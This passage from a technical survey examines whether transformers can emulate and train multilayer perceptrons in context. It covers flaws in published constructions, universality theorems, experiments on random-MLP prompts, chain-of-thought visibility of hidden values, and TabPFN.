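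The bound has a further problem even where the loss is strongly convex. It is

[(1 + ηM)ˡ/M + (1 − 2ηMm/(M + m))^(l/2)] ε

The second term describes how exact gradient descent approaches the minimum. According to the proof, it should be multiplied by the starting distance from the minimum, not by ε. Wang and colleagues suggest η = 1/l to stop the first term from growing. But with the correct factor, this choice leaves the bound at a fixed share of the starting distance (about 40% for M = 10 and m = 1), however many steps the transformer takes. This can be repaired, because strong convexity makes each exact step shrink the distance between two runs if η is small enough. Errors then stay bounded without setting η as low as 1/l, as they do in the method of Yan and colleagues.

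### Starting from zero

Starting from zero weights works well for linear models. In the 2024 preprint of *Transformers are Deep Optimizers*, Wu and colleagues also start the MLP from all-zero weights, but the weights of a ReLU network with at least one hidden layer then never change. In the two-layer formula, the gradient for uₖ has the hidden value r(vₖ · xᵢ) as a factor, which is 0, and the gradient for vₖ has uₖ as a factor, which is also 0. The same happens with more layers, because every part of the gradient still has a zero hidden value or a zero weight matrix as a factor.

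The published version keeps the zero start. Its abstract still describes the emulated network as an "N-layer ReLU network", although the theorem requires the activation function and its slope to be smooth. ReLU doesn't meet this requirement, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 and a finite sum of ReLUs can't approximate a jump accurately. Wu and colleagues give the sigmoid as an example of a function that does meet it.

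With sigmoids, the gradient isn't entirely zero at the start, because a sigmoid unit outputs ½ when its weights are zero. But all the units in a hidden layer start with the same weights and receive the same gradient, so they stay identical. However wide the network is, it can compute only what a network with one unit per layer could. The output of such a network is a monotonic function of a single weighted sum of the inputs, so it can't compute XOR. XOR would need the sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) to be both larger, or both smaller, than the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which is impossible because the two pairs of sums have the same total.

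The tanh function also meets the smoothness requirement, but tanh(0) = 0, so a tanh network gets stuck at zero just as a ReLU network does. The transformer would simulate every step of gradient descent accurately, but the emulated network would learn nothing.

A feed-forward layer at the start can easily correct this by writing any fixed list of unequal numbers into the weight slots. The rest of the construction still works because Wang and colleagues' theorem for a single step holds for any current weights within the allowed range.

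### Simulating training and learning the function

Even if the transformer simulates each gradient descent step accurately, in-context learning succeeds only if the simulated training reaches weights that fit the examples and predict well on new inputs.

Wu and colleagues prove a form of convergence, using a lemma from Bai and colleagues. With enough steps, at least one step reaches weights where the gradient, adjusted for the projection, is small. But a small gradient only means that the loss is nearly flat there, and those weights may be near a good minimum, a poor one or none at all. For example, a tanh network with all its weights at zero satisfies the condition before training starts.

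Wang and colleagues offer their construction as an explanation of "why transformers can learn different types of function classes in-context". MLPs can approximate a very wide range of functions, so, they argue, a transformer that can train an MLP should be able to learn all of these functions from examples. They apply the argument to linear functions, smooth functions, and functions that are 1 inside a ball and 0 outside it.

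For the ball, a three-layer network with width of order 1/√δ is accurate to within δ, and the transformer needs on the order of 1/(δε²) heads per layer. A two-layer network can need a width exponential in the number of inputs, which would make the transformer very large. Wang and colleagues conclude that emulating deeper networks can save resources. Their comparison of network sizes is sound, but it doesn't cover how easily gradient descent can train the networks.

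The claims about predictions in all three cases rely on the bound that assumes strong convexity. Without that assumption, the theorems still show that the transformer can take accurate gradient steps on a network large enough to represent the function, but not that those steps lead to the function. Grosse's XOR network with on-off units is an extreme example of a network that can represent a function that gradient descent does not find. For linear functions, the transformer can avoid this problem by training a linear model directly, where the guarantees of Bai and colleagues apply. The ball and general smooth functions would require a result about MLPs themselves, namely a proof that gradient descent succeeds on the emulated network.

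Even such a proof would not justify the word "why", because a trained transformer may use another method. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the transformers they trained differ from the one they constructed.

Wu and colleagues also have the practical aim of letting one large pretrained model train many other networks through its prompt, without a separate training run for each. But their construction does far more arithmetic than ordinary training. It also works only for networks of the depth and width that its layers were built for, so training a network of a different shape requires a different transformer.

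## Approximating any in-context learner without simulating an algorithm

In-context learning turns examples and a query into a prediction, so it is a function, and a large enough transformer might approximate that function directly. This would give another kind of existence proof, one that doesn't depend on whether an emulated network trains successfully. The lookup table that Wu and colleagues' softmax construction relies on already worked this way.

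### A prompt as a distribution of tokens

Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2025), in *Transformers Are Universal In-Context Learners*, treat the context as a probability distribution μ over tokens instead of a list. A context of n tokens gives each token probability 1/n. Softmax attention fits this description because its output is one sum over the tokens divided by another. Dividing both sums by n turns them into averages over μ, which are defined even for infinitely many tokens.

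The description μ leaves out the order and number of the tokens. Duplicating every example in a prompt changes neither μ nor the output of a transformer without masks or position codes. But a good learner should often respond to repetition. For example, ridge regression with one input u, one label v and penalty λ estimates the slope as Σuv/(Σu² + λ). For λ = 1 and the single example (1, 2), the slope is 1. With two copies of the example it is 4/3, because the penalty has less effect when there is more data. A function of μ has to use averages instead of sums, as Furuya and colleagues do in their regression example, and this gives 1 in both cases. One way to recover the usual estimate is to add the number of examples to each token as an extra coordinate.

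### What continuity requires

The theorem applies to every continuous map from a context and a query to an output, as long as the tokens come from a bounded, closed set. "Continuous" means that a small change in the distribution changes the output only a little. The Wasserstein distance measures the change in the distribution by how much probability has to move and how far.

Least squares without a penalty fails this test. The single example (0.01, 0.01) gives a slope of 1, and moving it slightly to (0.01, −0.01) changes the slope to −1. Ridge regression, using averages and λ = 0.1, gives slopes of about 0.001 and −0.001 for the same two examples. Furuya and colleagues confirm that ridge regression is continuous for any λ above zero.

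Looking up one item in a very long prompt also fails the continuity requirement. If the answer depends on a single example out of n, changing that example's label moves only 1/n of the probability. As n grows, the change in μ shrinks to zero but the answer still flips, so no continuous map on contexts of every length can do this lookup. This problem disappears for a fixed number of tokens, because the output only has to vary continuously with the tokens themselves.

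### What stays fixed as the precision rises

Furuya and colleagues prove that, for tokens with d coordinates and an output with d′ coordinates, some transformer comes within any chosen ε of the target map for all contexts and queries at once. Whatever the ε and the context length, its tokens need at most d + 3d′ coordinates and each layer needs at most d′ heads. For example, 14 coordinates per token and one head per layer are enough to predict one number from examples with ten inputs and a label. By comparison, storing even a small emulated network in every token took tens of thousands of coordinates.

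The number of layers and the size of the MLPs between the attention layers can grow with no stated limit. The reason lies in the proof, which starts from one-dimensional attention heads. Each head projects the tokens onto a line and averages them with softmax weights. Such heads can distinguish any two contexts. For example, the contexts {−1, 1} and {0, 0} both have mean 0, but if the score equals the token's value, softmax attention returns 0.76 for the first and 0 for the second. Varying the scale of the scores reveals the variance and all higher moments, which together determine a distribution on a bounded interval. In several dimensions, the projections in every direction determine the distribution.

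The rest of the argument uses the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. If a family of continuous functions on a suitable space includes a constant and, for any two distinct points, has a member that takes different values at them, then sums of products of its members can approximate every continuous function on that space. The transformer evaluates such a sum one factor at a time. Each token holds its original content, the current factor, the running product and the running total, which accounts for the d + 3d′ coordinates. After each attention layer, an MLP multiplies the running product by the new factor, as the ReLU gadgets above do. A sum of 100 products with five factors each takes about 500 blocks.

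But Stone–Weierstrass doesn't give the number of products or factors, or the range of the intermediate values. The size of the multiplication gadgets depends on that range, so the theorem doesn't give their size either.

Furuya and colleagues prove a similar theorem, with extra conditions, for text-generating models, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. One condition is that the first position carries at least a fixed share σ of the probability. In an ordinary prompt of n tokens that share is 1/n, so a single transformer covers prompts of at most 1/σ tokens.

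*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) proves universality for transformers with a stability guarantee, meaning that their output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the context. The proof covers only transformers that output a single number, and the case of several outputs remains open.

### The best predictor for an unknown MLP

This approach reaches a learner that the gradient-descent constructions could not. Suppose that an MLP's weights come from a known distribution over a bounded range, and that its labels carry Gaussian noise with variance σ². Under squared error, the best possible prediction averages the outputs of all such MLPs at the query, weighting each network in proportion to

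exp(−(sum of its squared errors on the examples)/2σ²)

The average varies continuously with the examples and the query, so for any fixed number of examples from a bounded set, some transformer can approximate the best predictor as closely as desired. This does not require an emulated training run to converge.

The theorem also applies to bad learners. Some transformer approximates the negative of the best prediction, and another ignores the examples. Furuya and colleagues note that universality does not directly lead to conclusions about what transformers learn.

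### Shared features and coefficients from the examples

Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Meet In-Context Learning*, give a more explicit construction, with a bound on its error. They fix a class of functions in advance and build a set of features that works for all of them. Each feature is a ramp,

φ(z) = r(z + ½) − r(z − ½)

which rises from 0 to 1 as z goes from −½ to ½. Here z is τ(u · x − t), where u is a direction, t a position and τ the steepness of the ramp. Li and colleagues show that if they draw n directions and positions at random from a distribution suited to the class, some draw lets every function f in the class satisfy

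f(x) ≈ f(0) + c₁φ₁(x) + … + cₙφₙ(x)

Only the coefficients depend on f. The features act as a fixed hidden layer, as in von Oswald and colleagues' compromise, but Li and colleagues prove that one such layer can work for a whole class of nonlinear functions.

The transformer finds the coefficients by approximately solving the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Each iteration takes a gradient step and then applies soft thresholding, which moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the small ones to exactly zero. With a threshold of 0.2, 0.7 becomes 0.5 and −0.1 becomes 0. Two ReLU units per coefficient can compute this thresholding.

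This transformer does simulate an optimiser, but only on a convex problem, where the method is certain to approach the minimum. Starting from zero causes no problem because the features already differ from one another. The difficult, nonconvex part of fitting an MLP is choosing the hidden weights, and whoever builds the transformer chooses them beforehand, using knowledge of the class.

For N examples and L layers, Li and colleagues bound the expected squared error, up to a constant factor, by

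(√(log N/N) + n/L) C(C + σ) + C² log M/n

Here σ is the noise level, M is roughly the number of distinguishable function-and-input pairs at a given precision, and C measures how much high-frequency variation the class contains. The error falls with more examples, more features, and more layers to solve the Lasso, although extra features also require extra layers. Each token needs d + 2n + 7 coordinates.

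Suppose C is about 1, the noise is no larger, and log M is 100. Ignoring constants and other logarithms, an error of 0.01 requires about 10,000 examples, 10,000 features, tokens with 20,000 coordinates and a million layers. Halving the part of the error that depends on N takes about four times as many examples, whereas under the bound for linear regression in *Transformers as Statisticians* it takes twice as many.

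C can also be very large for MLPs. Li and colleagues bound it for two-layer sigmoid networks with a continuous spread of hidden units and a fixed limit on how densely output weight can be concentrated in any region of hidden weights. A network with a few units concentrates its output weight at a few points, so imitating all such networks would require a limit high enough to allow a tall, narrow peak anywhere. With ten inputs and peaks a tenth as wide as the range of each weight, this raises the bound on C by a factor of 10¹⁰. The theorem is therefore much more useful for classes whose hidden units are largely known in advance than for arbitrary small MLPs.

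### Plain MLPs are universal in context too

Kratsios and Furuya (2025) prove in *Is In-Context Universality Enough?* that plain MLPs also have in-context universality when they receive the whole context and the query as one long list of numbers. Universality alone therefore can't explain any advantage transformers have over MLPs at in-context learning.

The proof limits the context to a fixed window and records each distinct token with its frequency. With start and end markers, "The cat likes the dog" has seven tokens, six of them distinct, and "the" has frequency 2/7. The proof then divides the space of contexts and queries into small cells, and the MLP outputs one stored value for each cell. To identify the cell, the network computes Wasserstein distances between contexts, which a ReLU MLP can do exactly. The approximation can fail near the borders between cells, but the probability of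 an input falling there can be made small.

For a fixed number of examples, the basic conclusion essentially follows from the classical universal approximation theorem, because a prompt with N examples is a vector and the theorem covers continuous functions of vectors. Kratsios and Furuya add a treatment of contexts as unordered collections and an estimate of the network's size.

For ten distinct tokens and a window of ten, that estimate gives the part of the network that recognises a single cell a width of order 10! × 10² × 10, about 3.6 billion, and a depth of order 10¹³. The main theorem states a much smaller size, but it assumes tokens with at least Nᴺ coordinates, which is ten billion for N = 10.

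Kratsios and Furuya conclude that the transformer's advantage must come from statistics or optimisation, meaning how much data it needs or how well training works.

### Transformers and MLPs at equal compute

In *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2024) trained MLPs and transformers and compared them by total training compute. They also tested a simplified MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and alternates between mixing numbers within each token and mixing across tokens.

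In the regression task, each prompt has eight examples of a new linear function with eight inputs, plus a query. The plain MLP receives the whole prompt as 81 numbers. Its hidden layers have up to 2,048 units, and the transformers have a width of up to 512 and one attention head per layer. In the classification task, the query belongs to the same cluster as some of the examples, and the model has to give the query's label. The other tasks come from psychology experiments on relations between objects.

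| Task | Plain MLP against transformer |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, 8 examples | Transformer somewhat better with little compute; both near the optimum with more |
| Linear regression, longer prompts | Transformer far better; the MLP fails beyond 26 examples |
| Classification, 8 examples | MLP somewhat better with little compute; both near zero loss with more |
| Finding which of five points on a circle is nearest to a query | MLP clearly better |
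| Finding the displaced point in a cluster of six | MLP clearly better |
| Finding the one point of six that lies off a line | MLP slightly better |

With more than 26 examples in the prompt, the MLP's regression error approached the error from always guessing zero. The Mixer stayed near the optimum even for very long prompts, so attention isn't essential for this task. In classification, the MLP's loss stayed fairly flat as prompts grew longer.

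The MLP also handled some changes after training better than the transformer did. When Tong and Pehlevan changed the radius of the circle, the MLP still picked the nearest point, while the transformer quickly got worse. But no model did well when they trained it on points in clockwise order and then scrambled the order.

When trained on only a small pool of linear functions, all three architectures memorised the pool. With a larger pool, they switched to fitting the examples in the prompt. The transformer switched at a somewhat smaller pool size than the other two, so it could learn in context from less varied data.

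These comparisons may favour MLPs, because training used unlimited fresh data. Tong and Pehlevan expect transformers to do better when data is limited, and they leave open how MLPs would compare on real tasks at scale. In the psychology tasks, they also tried transformers only up to width 32, compared with 256 for MLPs.

### Same functions, different sizes

If both architectures can represent a learner, the existence of suitable weights can't explain why one of them learns it better, including on the tasks that MLPs won. The difference could come from statistics or optimisation, but also from the size of network each architecture needs. Zhao frames expressive capacity as which functions an architecture can approximate efficiently, and two universal architectures can differ greatly in how efficiently they approximate the same function.

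A single linear attention head can perform one step of gradient descent for linear regression, with 1,000 examples and eight inputs, using only 17 nonzero weights: eight to read the query, eight to read each example's input and one to scale its label. It applies the same weights to every example. An MLP needs at least one nonzero weight for every number it uses, or 9,008 in total, and about 9,000 multiplication gadgets to form the products. This is still tiny compared with the network in Kratsios and Furuya's proof, so their bound is a poor guide to the size of MLP needed for a simple learner. They also obtain their size bound for transformers by converting the MLP, so it doesn't show whether a transformer could be smaller.

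Reusing weights can also reduce the need for data. A transformer can apply what it learns from the first example in a prompt to the tenth, whereas a plain MLP has separate weights for each position and has to learn from data that the order of the examples doesn't matter. The Mixer, which reuses its within-token weights at every position, did well on the long regression prompts where the plain MLP failed.

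Universality guarantees that some MLP solves the task, but that failure at 27 examples may have occurred because the MLP has to be larger than those Tong and Pehlevan tried, or because training didn't find weights that would have worked with 2,048 units per layer.

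## Transformers trained on examples from random multilayer perceptrons

To see what transformers learn from training, researchers generate MLPs with random weights, compute their outputs on random inputs, and train a transformer to predict each output from the examples before it. They then test the transformer on MLPs not used in training. Garg and colleagues established this experimental design in 2022.

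### Two-layer networks with 100 hidden units

Their transformer has 12 layers, 8 heads per layer and 256 coordinates per token. It has the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but it starts from random weights and never sees any text. Each prompt comes from a new network

f(x) = Σₖ uₖ r(vₖ · x)

with 20 inputs and 100 hidden units. The inputs and the entries of vₖ are standard normal numbers, and the output weights uₖ are normal with variance 2/100. Training takes 500,000 steps of 64 prompts each, so the transformer sees 32 million different networks. The first prompts are easier, with 26 examples and only five nonzero inputs. Every 2,000 steps, Garg and colleagues add one input and five examples, until the prompts have all 20 inputs and 101 examples.

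For comparison, they train a new network of the same shape on the examples in each test prompt. They use Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, for 5,000 steps on batches of ten examples. They also try other learning rates, larger batches, 400 hidden units and plain gradient descent, but none of these changes does much better.

With 100 examples, the transformer and the trained network both have an error of 0.17, where always guessing zero would give an error of 1. The transformer makes its prediction in a single forward pass.

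Garg and colleagues then gave the same transformer examples from linear functions. Two ReLU units are enough to represent a linear function, but a randomly drawn network almost never computes one.

| Examples | Transformer | Trained network | Least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0 |

The transformer didn't just memorise the networks it was trained on. But it needs far more examples than least squares, which assumes that the function is linear and so is exact with 20 or more examples.

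### How much an error of 0.17 captures

The match at 0.17 is less informative than it looks, because much of a random network's output is easy to predict. Since r(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the network computes

f(x) = ½ Σₖ uₖ (vₖ · x) + ½ Σₖ uₖ |vₖ · x|

The first sum is a linear function of x, and on average it accounts for exactly half of the squared output. The second sum depends heavily on |x|, the length of x, because each |vₖ · x|, averaged over all directions of x, is a fixed multiple of |x|. With 20 inputs, a multiple of |x| accounts for another 33% of the squared output, leaving 17%.

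A predictor that gets these two parts exactly right, and knows nothing else about the hidden units, therefore has an error of 0.17. Estimating the 21 coefficients from only 100 examples by least squares would raise the error to about 0.22, so the transformer and the trained network must both have learned a little of the remainder. But most of what they predict correctly requires no knowledge of individual hidden units. The examples could hardly provide much more, since there are 100 of them and the network has 2,100 weights.

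This also helps explain the transfer to linear functions. Fitting the linear part well was the largest single gain available in training. A model trained on functions that also have a nonlinear part should fit 20 examples less closely than least squares does.

### Deeper networks

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with three-layer networks with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. They used a transformer of the same size but trained it on a tenth as many prompts as Garg and colleagues did, in 100,000 steps of 32 prompts. As the number of examples grew, the transformer's error again followed that of a network trained by gradient descent. They present this as support for their theorem that transformers can carry out such training internally.

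Wu and colleagues trained transformers, some with softmax attention and others with ReLU attention, on prompts of 50 examples from three-, four- and six-layer networks. They measured R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. The transformers' R² was close to that of networks trained directly on the examples for 100 epochs, or passes through the data. Wu and colleagues scored each of those networks at its best epoch, which favours them over the transformers, because picking that epoch requires knowing the test answers.

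Wu and colleagues also compared transformers with 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers, and the deeper ones did better. They suggest that extra layers let the transformer take more gradient steps, but extra layers can help almost any method. Their own ReLU construction also doesn't fit this explanation. It needs ten layers for a single gradient step on a three-layer network, so the models with 4, 6 and 8 layers couldn't take even one step with it, yet they too improved with depth.

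### Shifted inputs and longer prompts

Gradient descent doesn't depend on where the inputs come from, so a transformer that runs it should handle unfamiliar inputs about as well as direct training does. Wu and colleagues trained their transformers on inputs centred at −2 in every coordinate, then tested them on prompts in which 10%, 30% or 50% of the inputs were centred at +2. The predictions got worse as this share grew.

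The decline may have occurred because the transformer learned a method that works only near −2, or because the new prompts are harder. In a network without biases, about a third of the first-layer units are either on for nearly all inputs around −2 or off for nearly all of them, which makes the function closer to linear there. Around +2, the same units switch to the opposite state. A prompt with both kinds of input therefore shows more of the network's nonlinearity, which would also make direct training harder, so the useful measure is how much more the transformer declines than the baseline.

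*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) gives clearer evidence of dependence on the training distribution. It tests transformers on a nonlinear regression task with ten inputs between −1 and 1. The transformers can do very well on their training distribution, but they fail when the targets are rescaled or the input range is widened. Rescaling the targets doesn't make the task itself harder, since least squares just doubles its prediction if every target doubles.

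When Wu and colleagues extended the prompts from 50 examples to 75, the softmax transformers' predictions got worse. They attribute this to GPT-2's position codes, because training had not covered the added positions. Whatever the cause, extra data does not normally make gradient descent's predictions worse.

### Twelve layers and 256 coordinates

The trained transformers are also too small for the published constructions. For a two-layer network, Wang and colleagues' construction uses two transformer layers per gradient step, so a twelve-layer transformer can take six steps, or five if it also has to run the trained network on the query. Garg and colleagues' baseline takes 5,000 steps.

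For deeper networks, the 12-layer models of Wu and colleagues fall even further short of their ReLU construction.

| Emulated network | Transformer layers per gradient step | Steps that fit in 12 layers | Length of baseline training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 2 | 6 | 5,000 steps |
| Three layers | 10 | 1 | 100 epochs |
| Four layers | 12 | 1 | 100 epochs |
| Six layers | 16 | 0 | 100 epochs |

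Their softmax construction needs only four layers per step, which would allow three steps at any depth, but it relies on an enormous lookup table.

Memory is just as limited, because the constructions keep a full copy of the emulated network's weights in every token. The two-layer networks have 20 × 100 + 100 = 2,100 weights and the three-layer networks of Wang and colleagues have 3,550, but each token has only 256 coordinates, which must also hold the example itself. The trained models also have only eight heads per layer, while a gradient error of 0.1 requires about 100, ignoring constant factors.

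Spreading the weights over several tokens would help, but not enough. In the format of Garg and colleagues, a prompt with 100 examples and a query has 201 tokens, with 51,456 coordinates in all, which is more than enough for one network. However, their transformer makes a prediction after every example, using only the examples so far. Training a separate network for each of these 100 predictions would produce 210,000 weights, about four times the number of coordinates.

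The trained models therefore can't be using the published constructions as written. They could still be using gradient descent in some more compact form.

### Gradient descent without storing the weights

A transformer can take gradient steps on the hidden weights without ever writing them down. Let V be the matrix with the vₖ as its rows, zⱼ = Vxⱼ the inputs to the hidden units on example j, and δᵢ the derivative of example i's loss with respect to zᵢ. A gradient step adds −(η/N) Σᵢ δᵢxᵢᵀ to V, so it adds

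−(η/N) Σᵢ δᵢ (xᵢ · xⱼ)

to zⱼ. This is linear attention, with xⱼ as the query, the xᵢ as keys and multiples of the δᵢ as values. Von Oswald and colleagues avoided storing the weights of a linear model in much the same way, by recording each step's effect on the examples.

If the output weights stay fixed, a token needs 20 coordinates for x, one for y, 100 for z and 100 for δ, for a total of 221, which fits into 256. Unlike the sketch, most of the trained models use softmax, and their tokens can attend only to earlier ones, so each δ would have to come from a network trained on the earlier examples alone. But the models' size doesn't rule out an approximate version of the sketch.

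The small number of steps isn't decisive either. The baseline starts from random weights for every prompt, but a transformer could learn a good starting point and good step sizes over 32 million prompts. Six well-chosen steps might then achieve as much as thousands of the baseline's steps.

### Other methods that make similar predictions

A transformer could also match the baseline without gradient descent on hidden weights. Its lower layers could compute a fixed set of features, such as the 20 inputs, the length of x and some products of inputs, and its upper layers could fit a linear function of those features. By the calculation above, the 20 inputs and the length of x alone reduce the error to about 0.22.

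The training objective depends only on average squared error, so it doesn't favour gradient descent over such methods. The weighted average over MLPs described earlier gives the lowest possible error, whereas gradient descent from random weights produces only a single network. If pretraining worked perfectly, the transformer would do at least as well as the baseline, and any remaining match between them would be a coincidence of the particular task.

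None of these three experiments measured the transformer's internal vectors, so they can't distinguish between the possible methods. Comparing more predictions would help only on inputs where the methods give different predictions, such as inputs chosen to distinguish a fixed set of features from a trained hidden layer.

### A fixed hidden network with a new linear function

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?*, made the task easier to analyse by changing only part of the function between prompts. The outputs are

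y = w · Φ(x) + noise

where Φ is an MLP with one to four layers whose random weights stay the same throughout pretraining and testing. Only the linear weights w are new in each prompt. The transformer can therefore build Φ into its own weights during pretraining, and has to learn only w from the examples. (Wang and colleagues' second experiment was of this type. Their functions were weighted sums of squared inputs, and the transformer's error went to zero as the examples increased.)

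The optimal predictor for this design is ridge regression on Φ(x), with a penalty that depends on the noise. Guo and colleagues trained separate 12-layer transformers for each choice of Φ and noise level, and their predictions were consistently close to the optimal ones. Making Φ wider or adding noise raised the error noticeably, while making Φ deeper had less effect.

They also looked for the two stages inside the transformer using linear probes, which are linear regressions that predict some quantity from a layer's token vectors. A low error means the quantity is easy to read from that layer. The probes recovered Φ(xᵢ) most accurately between layers 1 and 5, and deeper versions of Φ took more layers to appear. At about layers 5 and 6, a less accurate copy appeared in the token of the matching yᵢ. The error in recovering the ridge prediction fell steadily from layer to layer. In the clearest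 case, with a four-layer Φ, the transformer computed Φ by layer 5, copied it at layer 6 and improved its prediction from layer 7 onwards.

A probe shows that a layer contains information, but the transformer might not use it. Guo and colleagues therefore tested the upper layers separately. They cut a trained transformer at layer 4, replaced the lower part with a small trainable input layer, and gave it linear regression problems without Φ. When the new input layer was a one-layer transformer, the predictions were nearly optimal. That one-layer transformer did no better on its own than guessing zero, so the original upper layers must have been doing the regression.

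This is much stronger evidence than a match in predictions. The construction for this task is also realistic in width and number of heads, since with 20 inputs and a Φ of width 20 it needs only 70 coordinates per token and five heads. But it needs many more layers than the trained transformer has. The number of layers it uses for the regression grows in proportion to κ, which is 101 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, whereas the trained transformer has about seven layers for that step. The trained transformer probably uses a faster method than the plain gradient descent in the construction.

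The same division of work appeared when each input depended on the previous three through a fixed MLP Φ and a linear map that was new for each prompt. The transformer first gathered the earlier inputs, then computed Φ on them and copied the result to the next token. When each prompt used one of several versions of Φ, the transformer still performed near the optimum, though not as close to it as with a single version.

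Guo and colleagues show that a trained transformer can contain an MLP and fit a linear function to its output. But the transformer learned the MLP's hidden weights during pretraining, and finding those weights is the hard part of learning an unknown MLP from examples. Guo and colleagues also note that their data are synthetic and their representation functions idealised.

### Prompts that show the hidden values

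Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, kept every weight new in each prompt but made the hidden layer visible. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. For a two-layer network with d inputs and k hidden units, the intermediate step is the vector s of hidden values. Li and colleagues compared three set-ups:

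- The examples contain only x and y.
- The examples contain x, s and y, and the transformer predicts y directly.
- The examples contain x, s and y, and the transformer first predicts s for the query, then uses its own prediction of s to predict y.

When the examples include s, each hidden unit and the output layer can be learned separately, which is easier than learning them all together. Each hidden unit has d unknown weights, and the same examples can be used for all k units. The output layer is linear in s and has k unknown weights. About max(k, d) examples are therefore enough, whereas examples of only x and y have to determine all kd + k weights together. For 20 inputs and 100 hidden units, this is about 100 examples instead of 2,100.

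ReLU slightly increases the number of examples needed. Suppose a unit computes r(2x₁ − x₂). The input (1, 0) gives 2, so the first weight is 2. The input (1, 1) gives 1, so the second weight is −1. But the input (0, 1) gives 0, which shows only that the second weight isn't positive. With random inputs, about half the examples give 0. Li and colleagues avoid this problem in their theorem by using leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of turning them into zero. Their experiments with two-layer networks use ordinary ReLU.

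With d = 10 and k = 8, a six-layer transformer that predicted s before y needed about 60 examples to bring its error close to zero. When the examples included s but the model had to predict y directly, the six-layer transformer failed and a 12-layer transformer succeeded. Without s in the examples, the 12-layer transformer still had a clear error after 100 examples.

Li and colleagues explain this last failure partly by the number of unknowns, but there are only 88 here, so 100 examples could in principle be enough. The six-layer transformer also failed without s in a smaller test, where k was 4 and there were just 44 unknown weights. A shortage of examples is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Finding the hidden weights from x and y is also a hard computation, and one forward pass may be too short for it, or training may not find a way to do it.

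The results for the step-by-step set-up match the theory well. Increasing k from 4 to 16 did not change the number of examples needed, but doubling d doubled it. With k = 64 and d = 10, 100 examples were no longer enough for a perfect fit. Li and colleagues then tested the two layers separately, giving the transformer the correct s when it predicted y. The error for the hidden layer was unchanged, while the output layer needed more examples, as expected for a regression with 64 unknowns.

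Their theorem describes a transformer that selects the values belonging to one layer of the MLP, fits that layer by gradient descent, and then does the same for the next layer. They tested the selection on six-layer networks without nonlinearities, in which each layer was one of four fixed matrices. After training the transformer, they substituted random numbers for all the intermediate values except those just before and after the layer in question. The errors stayed the same, so the transformer was not using the replaced values.

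The same networks show that intermediate steps can simplify pretraining. When every step is visible, the transformer only has to learn four matrices, and a single example is enough to identify which one each layer uses. With only x and y, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible combinations of matrices. The transformer didn't memorise these, and its errors matched those of ordinary least squares. It had learned a general method that needed more examples than the best method for this class.

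Li and colleagues show that transformers can learn an MLP in context one layer at a time when the prompt includes the values of the hidden layers. This is easier than inferring the network from inputs and outputs alone, which are all that ordinary examples provide.

### TabPFN, a predictor for tables

Training on random functions has also produced a practical tool, TabPFN, which predicts a missing column of a table from the other columns. It learns in context, using the complete rows as examples and the incomplete row as the query. TabPFN is a prior-data fitted network, meaning its developers chose a distribution over prediction problems, generated synthetic tables from it, and trained a transformer to predict held-out entries.

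According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), the original TabPFN trained on a mixture of two kinds of table. Some came from Bayesian neural networks, which are networks with weights drawn from a probability distribution. Others came from causal-style generators, in which some variables determine others. *TabClustPFN* (2026) puts the number of synthetic datasets at about 130 million and describes the aim as approximating

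p(y | x, D) = ∫ π(y | x) p(π | D) dπ

Here D is the set of complete rows in the table, and π is a process that could have generated the data. The formula averages the predictions of all such processes, giving more weight to those that fit D. For tables from random networks, this is the weighted average over MLPs described above, except that it produces a probability distribution instead of a best guess.

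The latest published version is from May 2026. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports the table sizes at which each version reached state-of-the-art results.

| Version | Rows | Columns | Weights in the classification model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
| 2 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| 2.5 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 200 | 53 million |

Version 3 also handles 100,000 rows with 2,000 columns, or 1,000 rows with 20,000. Like the original, it trains only on synthetic data. The main test is TabArena, a benchmark of 51 real datasets. TabArena's creators chose them from 1,053 candidates, according to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025). In a single forward pass, TabPFN-3 outperforms every other model on the benchmark, including ones tuned for hours on each dataset. On datasets of up to a million rows, it also beats gradient-boosted trees, long the standard method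 for tables, even when the trees are tuned for eight hours. A version that uses more computation for each prediction leads all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about three comparisons out of four.

These results show that learning from artificial functions can be useful for other things, which the experiments with random MLPs left in doubt. They don't show that random MLPs are the part of the training data that matters, because the original mixture also contained causal generators, and Prior Labs trained version 3 on tables from an improved causal model.

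TabPFN's accuracy also does not suggest that it trains an MLP internally. In version 3, the last step of classification averages the labels in the complete rows, using attention weights that depend on how well each row's vector matches the query's. Prior Labs describes this as a soft form of nearest-neighbour search. The earlier layers could compute those vectors in many ways, but the design does not include an emulated network that produces the answer.

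## Do trained transformers run gradient descent internally?

The experiments with random MLPs compared predictions, which rarely reveal the method that produced them. A transformer's internal computation is easier to study on linear regression, because researchers can write down each standard algorithm and its intermediate results. Most of the direct evidence about gradient descent in trained transformers therefore concerns linear models, which have no hidden layer to train.

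### One attention layer and one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten noiseless examples of a new linear function of ten inputs. They compared it with the layer they had built by hand, which takes one gradient step from zero weights, using the best learning rate they could find. The two layers agreed on every test:

- They had the same average error, and their individual predictions were almost identical.
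- Their sensitivities, meaning how quickly the prediction changes with each input coordinate, pointed in almost exactly the same direction. A linear predictor's sensitivities are its weights, so this test compares the whole function that each layer fits to a prompt.
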